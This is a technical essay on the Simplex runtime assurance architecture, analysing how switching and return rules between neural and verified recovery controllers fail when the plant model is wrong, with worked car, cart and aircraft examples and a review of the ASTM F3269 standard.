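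Abdi and colleagues run both controllers and the switching logic on a single processor. In each cycle the recovery controller runs first and places its command in the actuator's buffer. The advanced controller runs next. The switching logic runs last and replaces the stored command only if the advanced controller's command passes the check. If either later program crashes, the recovery command is already in place. If a safety-critical task misses its expected finishing time, a hardware timer restarts the computer, which reloads its software from read-only memory and repeats the interrupted tasks. Engineers can prove that the repeated tasks still meet their deadlines, provided that faults are far enough apart and can only stop the verified programs from producing output, not change that output.

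Jäger and colleagues timed 81,749 decisions by their switching logic on the physical robot. Decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, well within the 50-millisecond control period. The measured maximum isn't a proven bound, though, and they call for a formal timing analysis to explain why it is so far above the average.

Premise 4 has received less attention in control papers. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) leaves uncertainty in its rover's sensor readings and actuation to future work. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have access to the full state. They note that software can usually reconstruct missing state variables from past states and commands, but that doing so is error-prone. If the reconstruction uses the plant model, as estimators commonly do, premise 4 also depends on the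 model.

Perception Simplex applies the architecture to the sensing software of autonomous cars. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it runs a simple geometric obstacle detector that uses a laser scanner alongside the neural perception system. Engineers can prove that the detector finds any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. From this they derive a maximum speed at which the car can still stop in time. If the neural system misses an obstacle that the simple detector finds, the car brakes.

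The simple detector signals a stop for every obstacle in its field of view. Synergistic Simplex reduces unnecessary braking by letting the safety software use lane positions from the neural system to ignore most obstacles outside the car's lane. Bansal and colleagues prove that this preserves the original guarantee when only obstacle detection fails. Their proof requires lane detection to be independent of obstacle detection, meaning that neither output feeds into the other. In their main test system, however, one end-to-end network produces both outputs, so a fault in its shared layers might corrupt both, and the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

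Their guarantee also assumes working sensors, stationary obstacles and working brakes. They defend the brake assumption as standard in Simplex designs, and they exclude brake failures from the guarantee because the safety layer neither monitors nor controls the braking system. In their design, weak brakes would make the maximum safe speed wrong, and no component would check for the error.

### Returning command to the advanced controller

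According to Phan and colleagues, the recovery controller in the traditional design never gives up control once it has taken over. This is acceptable for an aircraft that is about to land, but a delivery robot that switched once would never complete its round at normal speed. The robot needs a two-way design, which adds a *return rule* for handing control back.

If the return rule were the opposite of the forward rule, the two controllers could alternate rapidly. The advanced controller would push the plant towards the boundary, the recovery controller would push it back slightly, and the advanced controller would immediately regain command. Rapid alternation wears out actuators and can upset the plant's motion. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) formally defines two-way Simplex with no limit on the number of switches, so designers have to choose conditions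 that prevent rapid alternation.

The usual remedy for rapid switching is a gap between the two thresholds. Mehmood and colleagues hand over when h < λ and return command only when h > mλ, with m greater than 1, intending to prevent another handover for at least m cycles. For the car, h stays constant under full braking, while λ shrinks as the car slows. If the recovery controller takes over at 1 m and 1.3 m/s, h is 0.155. With m = 1, the advanced controller would regain command at about 0.78 m/s, where it could trigger another handover almost at once. With m = 3, the car has to slow to about 0.26 m/s first. A wider gap means fewer switches but leaves the slower controller in command for longer. In Mehmood and colleagues' simulation, 15 flocking robots spent only 2.47% of the time under recovery control.

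Phan and colleagues offer two return rules for Neural Simplex, their design for neural-network controllers. The simpler one returns command to the neural controller when the state is far enough from the switching boundary. The other simulates that controller on the plant model for several steps and returns command if the forward rule would not trigger at any step.

Phan and colleagues write that the choice of return rule doesn't affect safety, and so do Damare and colleagues. This is true only if the forward rule never calls for a handover when the return rule is satisfied, a condition that Phan and colleagues state themselves. The condition matters because, in both designs, the switching logic doesn't apply the forward rule in the cycle in which it returns command.

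Damare and colleagues' return rule doesn't guarantee this condition. It returns command to the advanced controller when h is at least mT times its current rate of change and the state variables are far enough from their operating limits. Under full braking, the car's h doesn't change, so the first requirement holds as soon as the recovery controller takes over. With m = 2 and a top speed of 2 m/s, a car that starts 1 m from the wall at 1.3 m/s and brakes for one cycle is then 0.875 m away at 1.2 m/s and meets both requirements. The advanced controller regains command and accelerates fully. One cycle later, the car needs 0.845 m to stop but has only 0.75 m left. Damare and colleagues mention a more cautious version that uses the maximum rate of change, but the easiest remedy is to apply the forward rule to the advanced controller's first command as well.

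Neural Simplex also tries to make handovers rarer by retraining the neural controller while the recovery controller is in control. The neural controller keeps producing commands, which are simulated instead of executed, and any that would have taken the plant out of the recovery region receives a large penalty. To test these penalties on an inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some controllers with them and others without, replacing each bad command with a safe one and training only on the replacement. In 1,000 test runs, the controllers trained with penalties never produced an unrecoverable command, while those trained on replacements produced at least one in every run. Because the simulation uses a plant model, retraining is a fourth way for model error to affect the system. The network could learn to avoid handovers in the model while still driving the real plant toward states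 from which it can't recover.

*Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) treats the return of command from the recovery controller as a planning problem. Its system first searches through simulated futures with different weather, traffic and component failures. It penalizes frequent switching only when deciding whether to return command, because a penalty on switching to the recovery controller could delay a switch the car needs. The search can be slow because the recovery controller is already in command. In simulated driving, the method led to fewer collisions and better performance than the alternatives tested.

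Their handover decision, however, has no proof like the one above. A neural network estimates each controller's speed and collision risk, and the system picks the controller with the better weighted score, so a high speed can outweigh some risk. Luo and colleagues assume designers will add verified switching conditions in real applications.

Jäger and colleagues' robot has two recovery controllers. One drives at 1 m/s and has the larger recovery region, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers faster. The switching logic can start with the slower controller and change to the faster one once the predicted state is in the faster one's region. It never changes back during the same recovery, which prevents rapid alternation between the two. It returns command to the advanced controller when V(x) ≤ αc, where V is a Lyapunov function, c defines an ellipse well inside the recovery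 region, and α is at most 1. Varying α between 0.8 and 1 made no systematic difference in simulation, which Jäger and colleagues attribute to the existing gap between the ellipse and the region's boundary.

They also argue that the system can switch controllers freely inside the ellipse because V is a common Lyapunov function. That argument holds for controllers that all make V decrease, and nobody has shown that the advanced controller does. After the return, the plant's safety again depends on the forward rule and all six premises.

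## What a wrong plant model does to the switch

If premise 6 is false and the plant doesn't behave as modelled, a Simplex system can fail in five ways. These failures need different remedies, and the obvious remedy for late switching makes needless switching more common.

| Failure | What happens | Where the argument breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Late switch | The recovery controller takes over in a state that it can no longer save | Premise 2 or 3: the prediction is too optimistic or the region too large |
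| Lost invariance | The plant leaves the recovery region while the recovery controller has command | Premise 3 |
| Needless switch | The recovery controller takes over although the plant was in no danger | No safety premise; the cost is performance |
| Repeated switching | Command passes back and forth between the controllers | The return rule, whose margin or waiting time is too short |
| Handover to the worse controller | The advanced controller would have handled the real plant better | Premise 3, plus an unstated assumption that the recovery controller is always the safer one |

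The plant here includes its brakes and actuators, so weak brakes count as a model error. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, uses a narrower definition. It counts a mismatch as a dynamics error only if the plant responds differently to the same executed action. If the action that reaches the plant differs from the one assumed in the prediction, the survey classes the mismatch as an execution failure.

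### Switching too late

A car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The recovery controller brakes as hard as it can. In the plant model, this slows the car at 8 m/s², but the road is slippery and the actual deceleration is 4 m/s². The switching logic chooses between the controllers every 0.1 seconds and assumes that the advanced controller can accelerate the car at no more than 3 m/s².

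1. In one cycle of full acceleration, the car would reach 20.3 m/s and cover 2.015 m.
2. On the model, stopping from 20.3 m/s takes 20.3²/(2 × 8) = 25.76 m.
3. The trigger threshold at 20 m/s is therefore about 27.8 m from the obstacle.
4. In reality, stopping from 20 m/s takes 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 m.
5. The car brakes fully over the 27.8 m it has and hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 4 × 27.8), or about 13.3 m/s (48 km/h).

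That is the best case, because the car covers 2 m between decisions. If it is just outside the threshold at one decision, the handover does not happen until the next one, at 25.8 m, and the impact speed is 13.9 m/s.

The car could no longer avoid the obstacle once it came within 50 m of it, 1.1 seconds before the handover. During that time the switching logic accepted about eleven consecutive commands, each of which correctly passed the check under the plant model.

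Evidence that the model is wrong appears soon after the handover, but too late to stop the car. The model predicts that a car under full braking can't leave the recovery region, whose boundary is at v²/16 metres. The real car starts 2.8 m inside that boundary and crosses it after about 0.29 seconds, which refutes the model. By then the car has 22 m left and needs 44 m, so no controller can stop it in time. A speed sensor would reveal the error earlier, because the first cycle of braking reduces the speed by 0.4 m/s instead of the predicted 0.8, but even that is too late. An advanced controller that drives smoothly never brakes hard, so nobody measures the maximum braking until the emergency. *Towards Safe World Models* describes the general case, in which a monitor may raise a correct alarm after the plant has crossed the boundary within which engineers verified the backup plan.

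In this example the region is too large. A switch can also come too late when the region is right and only the prediction is wrong. Suppose the brakes do deliver 8 m/s², but the engine can accelerate the car at 5 m/s² instead of 3. If the car is just outside the threshold and the advanced controller accelerates fully, then one cycle later the car needs 26.3 m to stop and has only 25.7 m. The recovery controller performs exactly as verified, but it takes over too late and the car hits the obstacle at about 2.9 m/s.

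If engineers design for 4 m/s², the threshold is about 53.5 m and the car stops in time on the slippery road. On a dry road, however, it must brake almost 26 m earlier than necessary, and at 27.8 m from an obstacle the advanced controller may now drive at only 14.2 m/s. Assuming 2 m/s² to cover ice raises the threshold to 105 m, and the advanced controller would then rarely be in control in a city.

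Late switching also appears in experiments. Jäger and colleagues tested a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. They computed its recovery regions from equations that leave out wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits. They then repeated their fault tests in a simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, and later on the physical robot, varying how many 50-millisecond cycles ahead the switching logic predicted. The table gives the range of the largest deviations from the path across the test settings.

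| Cycles predicted ahead | Simulator with wheel slip | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 to 3.3 m | 5.4 to 11.4 m |
| 5 | 1.0 to 1.2 m | 1.3 to 2.3 m |
| 10 | at most 0.9 m | up to 1.1 m |
| 15 | at most 0.5 m | at most 0.7 m |

Only the moment of the handover changed between rows; the recovery controllers and their regions stayed the same. Earlier handovers were enough to keep the robot within its limit, so the problem was probably mostly that the switch came too late. The longer prediction uses the same equations, so it is no more accurate. It works as a safety margin, and the designers found its size by trial. Ten cycles were enough in the simulator but led to three violations on the robot, all with the design that can change between two recovery controllers. Fifteen cycles prevented all violations, which is encouraging, but each setting had only four to eleven interventions. Jäger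 and colleagues suggest including slip, delay and acceleration limits in the offline verification, so that proven bounds could replace this tuning.

### A region that is no longer invariant

The cart on its track makes it possible to calculate exactly when a region stops being invariant. Suppose the actuator delivers only a fraction θ of the commanded acceleration, because of a low battery or a worn motor, say. The real plant is then

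x1' = x2,  x2' = θu,  u = −2x1 − 3x2

The engineers computed the ellipse V ≤ 1 for θ = 1. Putting the real plant into the derivative of V gives

V' = −θx1² + 2.5(1 − θ)x1x2 − (1.5θ − 0.5)x2²

With θ = 1 this is −x1² − x2², as before. For smaller θ the middle term can be positive, and the last term loses strength. V' is negative in every state except the resting point if θ is greater than 1/3 and

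θ(1.5θ − 0.5) > (1.25(1 − θ))²

This simplifies to θ² − 42θ + 25 < 0, so the ellipse remains invariant as long as θ is above 21 − √416, or about 0.604. The actuator can lose almost 40% of its strength before the proof fails. (The same inequality tolerates an actuator 41 times too strong, but only if the controller acts continuously. One that acts once per cycle would overshoot long before that.)

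Suppose the cart passes the middle at 2 m/s, the highest speed the ellipse allows there. With the recovery controller in command, the equations of motion give these results.

| θ | Is the ellipse invariant? | Farthest position reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.50 m |
| 0.7 | yes | 0.67 m |
| 0.5 | no | 0.88 m |
| 0.3 | no | 1.31 m |

At θ = 0.3, the cart reaches the buffer at 1 m after about 0.7 seconds and hits it at 0.86 m/s. The feedback loop is nevertheless stable, as it is for every θ above zero, so without the buffer the cart would come back and settle in the middle. This system would therefore pass a test that checks only stability.

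At θ = 0.5 the certificate is also void, but the cart does not reach the buffer. It drifts out of the ellipse after half a second, V rises to about 1.04, and the cart turns round at 0.88 m. From the worst starting state in the ellipse with the cart moving outwards, it turns round at about 0.92 m. A calculation over the whole ellipse shows that no starting state in it leads to the buffer unless θ falls below about 0.43, so between 0.43 and 0.604 the cart is still safe even though the proof no longer holds.

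A system can therefore lose its safety proof without having an accident. A record of safe recoveries doesn't establish that the region is invariant, because a system at θ = 0.5 would produce the same record. If the state leaves the region under recovery control, the plant has done something the model rules out, and the safety argument no longer applies to what happens next, though a collision won't necessarily follow.

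### How much error the proof can absorb

To calculate the value 0.604, we had to know that the error was in the actuator. Often engineers know only roughly how large the error is. Let e(x, t) be the difference between the real and the modelled rate of change of the state, and suppose its length is never more than ε times the length of the state:

x' = Ax + Bu + e(x, t),  ‖e(x, t)‖ ≤ ε‖x‖

With the recovery controller in command, the derivative of V = xᵀPx has the old term and a new one:

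V' = −xᵀQx + 2xᵀPe

Write λmin(Q) for the smallest eigenvalue of Q and λmax(P) for the largest eigenvalue of P. The first term is at most −λmin(Q)‖x‖². The second is at most 2λmax(P)ε‖x‖², a value it reaches only if the error points in the most harmful direction. V therefore decreases whenever

ε < λmin(Q) / (2λmax(P))

For the cart, Q is the identity matrix and λmax(P) is 1.309, so the proof holds for any ε below 0.382, even if the error is nonlinear or changes over time.

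This generality makes the bound much stricter than necessary for a weakened actuator. Such an actuator produces the error e = (0, (1 − θ)(2x1 + 3x2)), whose length can be as much as √13(1 − θ), or 3.61(1 − θ), times the length of the state. This factor stays below 0.382 only if θ is above 0.894. The general bound therefore permits the actuator to lose about 11% of its strength, while the exact calculation permits 40% and the first collision occurs at a loss of 57%.

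If engineers know only the size of an error, 0.382 is the best bound they can get from this V. The most harmful error, however, would mainly make the cart's position change at a rate different from its velocity, which no actuator fault can do. Engineers who know which physical part is uncertain can rule out such errors and prove much more with the same ellipse.

Some errors don't vanish when the plant is at rest. If the track slopes slightly, gravity pulls on the cart even in the middle. Wang and colleagues allow for this in RSimplex with the error bound l‖x‖ + b. With a constant error of size b, V no longer decreases close to the resting point, and the cart settles a little to one side. This does no harm as long as V still decreases everywhere on the edge of the ellipse. Every state there has a length of at least 0.874, so if l is zero, b can be as large as 0.382 × 0.874 = 0.33 m/s², which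 corresponds to a slope of about two degrees. An exact calculation for a slope, which again acts only on the velocity, gives nearly eight degrees.

### Needless switching

A conservative plant model protects against late switching by making the switch happen earlier, but most early switches are unnecessary. On a dry road, the car designed for 4 m/s² of deceleration brakes 53.5 m before an obstacle, when 27.8 m would be enough.

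Needless switching can come from the forward rule as well as from the plant model. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a comparative review, points out that the rule checks only whether the recovery controller could take over soon, not whether the advanced controller's own plan is safe. For example, when a car overtakes a lorry on a clear road, there may be a few seconds in the middle of the manoeuvre when it has no good way to turn back, although finishing is safe. A rule that requires a valid recovery after one fixed interval will stop the car from overtaking. The review describes a method called gatekeeper that reduces the problem by trying several switching times and accepting the plan if any of them works.

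A better estimate of the plant's circumstances can reduce both late and needless switching, but when the estimate is noisy, reducing one increases the other. Jäger and colleagues' switching logic selects its recovery region according to the path's curvature, which it estimates from nearby waypoints. When it uses five waypoints on either side, noise makes the path look more curved than it is and causes false interventions. Using thirty gives a steadier estimate but can underestimate a sharp bend, so the logic may miss a danger. They chose thirty for the robot, but a jump in the path after replanning still caused one false intervention, which lasted a single cycle.

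Model error can also increase the number of interventions without making the threshold wrong. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to choose both a command and the time until the next one. A fixed linear controller overrides the network whenever a linear prediction puts the plant beyond a threshold. They then changed the plant's mass by 30% in simulation without adjusting the linear controller or the thresholds.

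| Plant | 30% lighter | As modelled | 30% heavier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 30% of steps overridden | 0% | 5% |
| Pole on a cart | 14% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The size of the margin explains much of the difference. The pendulum's threshold is only 1.9 degrees inside the angle at which the linear controller reaches its torque limit, while the quadrotor's margin is 9 degrees. The pendulum result also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

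A further test suggests that these extra overrides were not false alarms. Haroon and colleagues retrained the networks on plants with randomly chosen masses, keeping the same thresholds and linear controller, and overrides on the light pendulum fell to zero. The original network had evidently learned behaviour that suited the heavier pendulum but drove the light one towards its limit. A rising override rate is therefore a useful sign that the recovery model, the advanced controller or both are out of date, but engineers can't tell from it which is the case.

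The linear controller can also take over almost completely. When Haroon and colleagues applied a constant torque to the pendulum, equal to a quarter of what its motor can deliver, the linear controller overrode the advanced controller at 89% of the steps. Every run still ended safely, but for practical purposes the linear controller was running the pendulum, and a user would have gained little from the neural network it overrode.

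### Repeated switching

Designers prevent rapid alternation between the controllers with a gap between the two thresholds or a minimum time under recovery control, and they usually calculate either value from the plant model.

With m = 3, the return rule of Mehmood and colleagues (h > mλ) leaves a gap of 2λ above the handover threshold λ. The plant needs at least two cycles to cross this gap at the fastest rate the model allows. If the real plant moves twice as fast, it can cross in one cycle, so the gap does little to slow the switching back and forth between controllers. The threshold λ is then also too small to guarantee a timely handover.

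A minimum time before switching back has a similar weakness. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) recommends the average dwell time, from switched-systems theory, as a simple way to decide when the recovery controller has stabilised the plant and may give up command. On the modelled cart, the slowest part of the motion decays as e^(−t), so a designer might reasonably wait three seconds, after which 5% of it remains. At θ = 0.3 it decays only as e^(−0.45t), so 26% remains after three seconds and the advanced controller takes command of a cart that is still swinging.

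A return rule that waits for a measured state avoids this mistake. Jäger and colleagues, who consider fixed dwell times too conservative, use such a rule. If the robot recovers slowly, it stays under recovery control for longer. On the physical robot, one setting with late handovers kept it there for an average of 24.5 seconds at a time.

With a wrong model, alternation between the controllers can cause an accident as well as wear out actuators. The advanced controller receives no information about why it lost command, and unless something has changed, it will drive the plant to the same boundary again. If the handover there is slightly late, each repetition risks an accident. With a latched design, the plant faces that risk only once before the release condition is met.

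### Handing over to the worse controller

All the remedies so far assume that an early handover is at worst a nuisance. On the modelled plant, switching from any state in the recovery region can't reduce safety, because the recovery controller is certain to keep the plant safe. Many engineers would say more generally that switching can only help, and that the recovery controller should have command whenever there is doubt, because it is verified and the advanced controller isn't.

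Suppose an aircraft's advanced controller is adaptive, meaning that it adjusts in flight to how the aircraft responds. The aircraft loses part of a wing. Over the next minute, the adaptive controller learns to fly the damaged aircraft by holding some opposite aileron, keeping the speed up and turning only gently. This puts the aircraft in an unusual state, close to the edge of a recovery region computed for an intact aircraft, so the switching logic hands control to the recovery controller. The recovery controller was also designed for an intact aircraft. It tries to level the wings with commands that would work if both wings were whole, and the aircraft rolls out of control.

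The cart example shows that such a reversal needs no unusual physics. Suppose the actuator's effectiveness drops to θ = 0.3 and the advanced controller has learned this. The cart passes the middle at 1.8 m/s, well inside the ellipse (V = 0.81). The actuator accepts commands up to 6.08 m/s², so it can now deliver at most 1.82 m/s².

1. The advanced controller commands full braking at once. This would stop the cart at 0.89 m, short of the buffer.
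2. The switching logic predicts that such hard braking will reduce V quickly, and accepts the command.
3. The real cart slows much less than predicted. At 0.56 m its state crosses the edge of the ellipse, and the switching logic hands over.
4. The recovery controller commands 4.4 m/s², and less as the cart slows, because that would be ample on the modelled cart. The actuator delivers 1.3 m/s².
5. About 0.6 seconds later the cart hits the buffer.

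The software met its specification, but the handover caused the collision. Abdi and colleagues note that the original Simplex design protects the plant only from faults in the complex controller. Here the complex controller had no fault, and the architecture cannot represent that.

Engineers do build such pairs. The 2021 edition of ASTM's runtime assurance standard includes an appendix example on neural-network-based adaptive flight control of an unmanned aircraft. *Formally Verified Switching Logic for Recoverability of Aircraft Controller* (Lal, McKinnis and colleagues, 2021) pairs a neural network with a linear controller for a small fixed-wing aircraft. The switch is meant to keep the network in command for as long as possible, so that it can go on learning, and to engage the linear controller before the aircraft gets into trouble.

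The safe zone is a set of limits on speed, angles and rates of rotation, drawn from earlier flights without problems. A larger zone, calculated backwards on a linear model, contains every state found from which the linear controller brings the aircraft back to the safe zone within a fixed time. Raising that time from 0.05 to 0.35 seconds reduced the number of steps under the linear controller from 220 to 56, out of 3,401.

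In the design for the damaged aircraft, the larger zone depends on the linear model, yet it admits states in which the aircraft may stall, provided that it recovers in time. A linear model assumes that lift keeps rising with the angle of attack, but in a stall lift stops rising. The switching logic also needs the angle of attack and the sideslip angle, which cheap sensors can't measure. Lal and colleagues warn that the usual estimator can diverge rapidly when the aircraft is far from its normal flight condition, and that it then feeds wrong information to the switch. An aircraft that has just lost part of a wing is likely to be far from that condition.

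Their work is poor evidence that the adaptive controller would do better on a changed aircraft, though it may well do so. They support the claim that neural controllers perform better in uncertain environments by citing a study on predicting the hatchability of poultry eggs. They tested their own design in simulation, with the flight computer in the loop, on a model similar to the one used to train the network. The network was so stable on that model that they had to invent an awkward trajectory to make the switch act at all.

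The best argument for switching is that nobody can verify in flight that the adaptive controller has learned to fly the damaged aircraft. It may have managed so far by luck, and if it were losing control, one would expect to see the aircraft approach the edge of the recovery region. The thought experiment stipulates that the controller has succeeded, but that information isn't available to any switching logic. A rule that leaves an unverified controller in command whenever the aircraft behaves strangely would remove the protection in many of the cases for which engineers installed it. Detecting the damage wouldn't be enough either, because Wang and colleagues' monitor can distinguish a changed plant from bad commands but can't determine which controller can fly the changed plant.

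The reply is strong, but it supports a different claim, that switching is the better policy on average. This depends on how often each situation occurs. In an invented example, damage of this kind happens on one flight in 10,000 and always leads to a handover. The damaged aircraft crashes 80% of the time under the recovery controller and 20% of the time under the adaptive controller. On an intact aircraft, the advanced controller causes a handover on one flight in 1,000, and half of those handovers prevent a crash. Out of 100 handovers, about 9 then involve a damaged aircraft. Switching prevents about 45 crashes and causes between 5 and 6, so the policy is clearly right.

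If the advanced controller improves until it causes a handover on only one intact flight in 100,000, about 91 of every 100 handovers will involve a damaged aircraft. In those 100 handovers, switching prevents 4 to 5 crashes and causes about 55. The harm per flight is the same as before, but the benefit per flight is a hundredth of what it was, because the advanced controller hardly ever makes the mistakes the switch is meant to catch.

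So the case for switching weakens as advanced controllers get better, unless the recovery controller's model improves too. A handover usually means that the software has failed when the advanced controller is poor, but is more likely to mean that the plant has changed when the advanced controller is excellent. If the plant has changed, the recovery controller is relying on a model that no longer matches it.

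## What ASTM F3269 asks for and what it leaves to the designer

Engineers who build a Simplex system for an aircraft can work from ASTM F3269, a technical standard written by committees of manufacturers, researchers and regulators. The standard's list of terms does not include the plant model, but designers need a plant model to set the limits, calculate how long a recovery takes and show where the system works.

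### Two editions and their standing with regulators

ASTM's committee on unmanned aircraft approved the first edition of F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), in September 2017. It was meant to help an applicant show an aviation authority that an unmanned aircraft flies safely even though it contains a complex function. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), dropped "flight" and "unmanned" from the title. Designers may now apply it to crewed aircraft and ground systems, and a person can act as either controller. ASTM lists this edition as active and still includes it in the May 2026 contents list for its volume of aircraft standards (ASTM, 2026).

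The working group behind the revision explained its choices while the text was still a draft. According to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (2021), in *ASTM F3269*, the protected system may be an aircraft, an engine or a single function on board. The standard therefore uses the term "larger system" for whatever contains the runtime assurance system, and the applicant defines that larger system with the authority.

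To comply with ASTM F3269, designers derive requirements for their own system from the standard, write them into the specification of the larger system, and verify and validate them there. In the standard, "shall" marks a mandatory requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" an option. Designers set the figures in the specification, such as the height at which a recovery begins.

In the 2017 edition, ASTM expected the practice to become "an acceptable, but not the only, means of compliance". Staff of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, took part in the revision, and one of them contributed an example to its appendices. Their participation does not amount to FAA acceptance of the standard. When the FAA accepts a standard, it can publish a notice. For example, *Accepted Means of Compliance; Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* accepts a different ASTM standard,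 F3586-22, with some additions.

According to the 2021 edition, no accepted formal guidance existed at the time for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions. Three years later, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* still found that the industry lacked a method for assuring the safety of AI. The FAA intends to use industry consensus standards where appropriate. In slides presented that September, the FAA (2024) listed runtime assurance under supporting research.

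Manufacturers also hoped the FAA would agree that monitors built to the standard are sufficient. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a presentation from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, describes this as the goal. With that agreement, a manufacturer could change the complex function and its avionics and sensors without recertifying the aircraft.

### The four components

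ASTM F3269 requires four components around the complex function, and designers must develop each to the level of assurance that the larger system's specification sets.

The *input manager* receives data from sensors and other systems. It discards or marks out-of-range values, checks the rest for consistency, and passes them on with their accuracy, precision, update rate and age. The recovery function may accept data only from the input manager. The input manager thus supports premise 4 of the safety proof, that the measured state is the true one.

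The *safety monitor* must detect behaviour that indicates the larger system will leave its safe state, which requires prediction. It must also be able to transfer command to a recovery function, between recovery functions, and back to the complex function. If a design uses several monitors whose outputs could conflict, an arbitrator must settle on one choice.

The *RTA switch* carries out that choice. It accepts instructions only from the safety monitor and must always connect exactly one source to the output.

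The *recovery function* must have a command ready when the monitor selects it and keep the output within the predefined bounds. A system can have several recovery functions, in which case the monitor needs a priority scheme, such as choosing the one with the least risky outcome.

Designers can monitor commands, the behaviour of the larger system, or both. The choice affects how easily errors in the plant model go unnoticed. For example, a monitor might check only that pitch commands stay within 15 degrees. Engineers would have used a plant model during design to conclude that such commands keep the aircraft safe, and nobody checks that conclusion in flight. A monitor that tracks height and sink rate at least measures what the real aircraft is doing, even if it then uses the same model to predict what comes next.

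Recovery functions also differ in how much they require of the model. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo aircraft from the German Aerospace Center whose runtime assurance system ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area. The system's designers need to know where the aircraft will come down, but not how to keep it flying.

Another example in the paper is an experimental aircraft with a neural network that learns how the real aircraft differs from its designers' model. The recovery function is a human safety pilot, who can feel an unexpected response and adjust to it, which a fixed controller designed on the original model could not do.

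### Bounds and thresholds

*Predefined bounds* are the acceptable limits that keep the larger system in a safe state. They mark the edge of the safe set, and the trigger threshold lies inside them. ASTM allows both the bounds and the threshold to be static or dynamic, but designers determine them at design time either way.

(Readers of the standard should be careful with the phrase "recovery region". ASTM uses it for the band between the threshold and the bounds, and a plant can be in that band and already beyond saving.)

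The standard describes four scenarios. The system may never reach the threshold. It may cross the threshold, recover, and return command to the complex function. It may stay between the threshold and the bounds, where it is safe but the recovery function remains in control. Or the recovery function may fail to keep the system within the bounds.

ASTM is strict about the last case: "Any violation of this bound is a failure of the RTA System." The runtime assurance (RTA) system has failed even if the recovery controller pulls up exactly as specified and the aircraft descends below its minimum height only because the real pull-up is weaker than the modelled one. This is the right definition, since the system's purpose is to keep the aircraft above that height. But it is more useful for investigating an accident than for preventing one, because it identifies a failure only after the aircraft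 has passed the limit.

Before that point, a wrong model is easy to mistake for a bad complex function. ASTM defines the safety monitor's purpose as discovering misbehaviour of the complex function. In the 2017 edition, ASTM advised that repeated handovers during one mission may indicate that the complex function is not performing properly. Haroon and colleagues showed with a lightened pendulum that a changed plant can also cause them. ASTM removed the advice in the 2021 edition, which recommends only that designers prevent frequent switching. That protects the actuators but does not help identify the cause of the switching.

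### A timing budget

The threshold has to leave enough room for the whole recovery, which the 2017 edition budgeted for explicitly. ASTM defined the response time as the sum of three delays: the time to sense and process the inputs, the time to decide, and the time for the recovery function to begin acting. The *recovery time* also included the vehicle dynamics and, if a person was involved, a human response time. Designers placed the threshold, or "soft limit", far enough inside the "hard limit" to allow for the recovery time, and could add a safety buffer if the risk assessment called for one.

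The 2021 edition is worded differently, but it still requires designers to quantify and address all timing from sensor input to the completion of the recovery, including latency and time constants. That span includes the time the vehicle takes to perform the recovery.

Suppose an unmanned aircraft is sinking at 30 m/s towards its minimum permitted height. The delays are 0.2 seconds for the inputs, 0.1 for the decision and 0.2 for the recovery controller to act, and the sink rate stays constant throughout. In the plant model, the recovery controller's pull-up accelerates the aircraft upward at 10 m/s².

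1. During the 0.5 seconds of delay, the aircraft loses 15 m.
2. The pull-up takes 3 seconds to stop the descent, and the aircraft loses another 30²/(2 × 10) = 45 m.
3. The total loss is 60 m. The designers add a buffer of 10 m and set the threshold 70 m above the minimum height.
4. The real aircraft accelerates upwards at only 7 m/s². The pull-up uses 30²/(2 × 7) = 64 m, for a total of about 79 m.
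5. The aircraft passes the minimum height while still sinking at about 11 m/s, and goes roughly 9 m below it.

The delays account for half a second of the planned 3.5 seconds and a quarter of the planned height loss. Engineers can measure them on the actual hardware and set limits for them. The other three quarters of the height loss comes from a single number in the plant model.

That number can be wrong even for an undamaged aircraft. To accelerate upwards at 10 m/s², the wings must supply about 19.8 newtons of lift per kilogram, because 9.8 of them only balance gravity. If the maximum lift stays the same and the aircraft is 10% heavier than modelled, 18 newtons per kilogram are available and the upward acceleration falls to 8.2 m/s², which is enough by itself to use up the entire 10 m buffer. If the aircraft is 18% heavier, the acceleration is 7 m/s², as in the example.

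This affects the goal that Cofer describes. New avionics and sensors installed with the new complex function may make the aircraft heavier. The runtime assurance software would be unchanged and would still meet its specification, but its threshold would be too low. A manufacturer who wants to skip recertification therefore has to show both that the monitor still works and that the upgrade has not changed the plant.

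A dynamic threshold does not solve the problem by itself. Let the monitor recalculate the required height in every cycle from the current sink rate v:

threshold = 0.5v + v²/(2 × 10) + 10

The threshold now changes with the aircraft's speed, but the designers fixed the figure of 10 m/s² in advance. The results below are for a true acceleration of 7 m/s².

| Sink rate | Threshold above minimum height | Height the real aircraft needs | Outcome |
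|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 38.6 m | stops 1.4 m above the minimum |
| 30 m/s | 70 m | 79.3 m | 9.3 m too low |
| 40 m/s | 110 m | 134.3 m | 24.3 m too low |

A flight test at a sink rate of 20 m/s would succeed, but recoveries from steeper dives, which are more dangerous to test, would still fail. In the 20 m/s test, the aircraft would lose 29 m during the pull-up instead of the predicted 20 m, but the team would see the error only if it compared the two figures.

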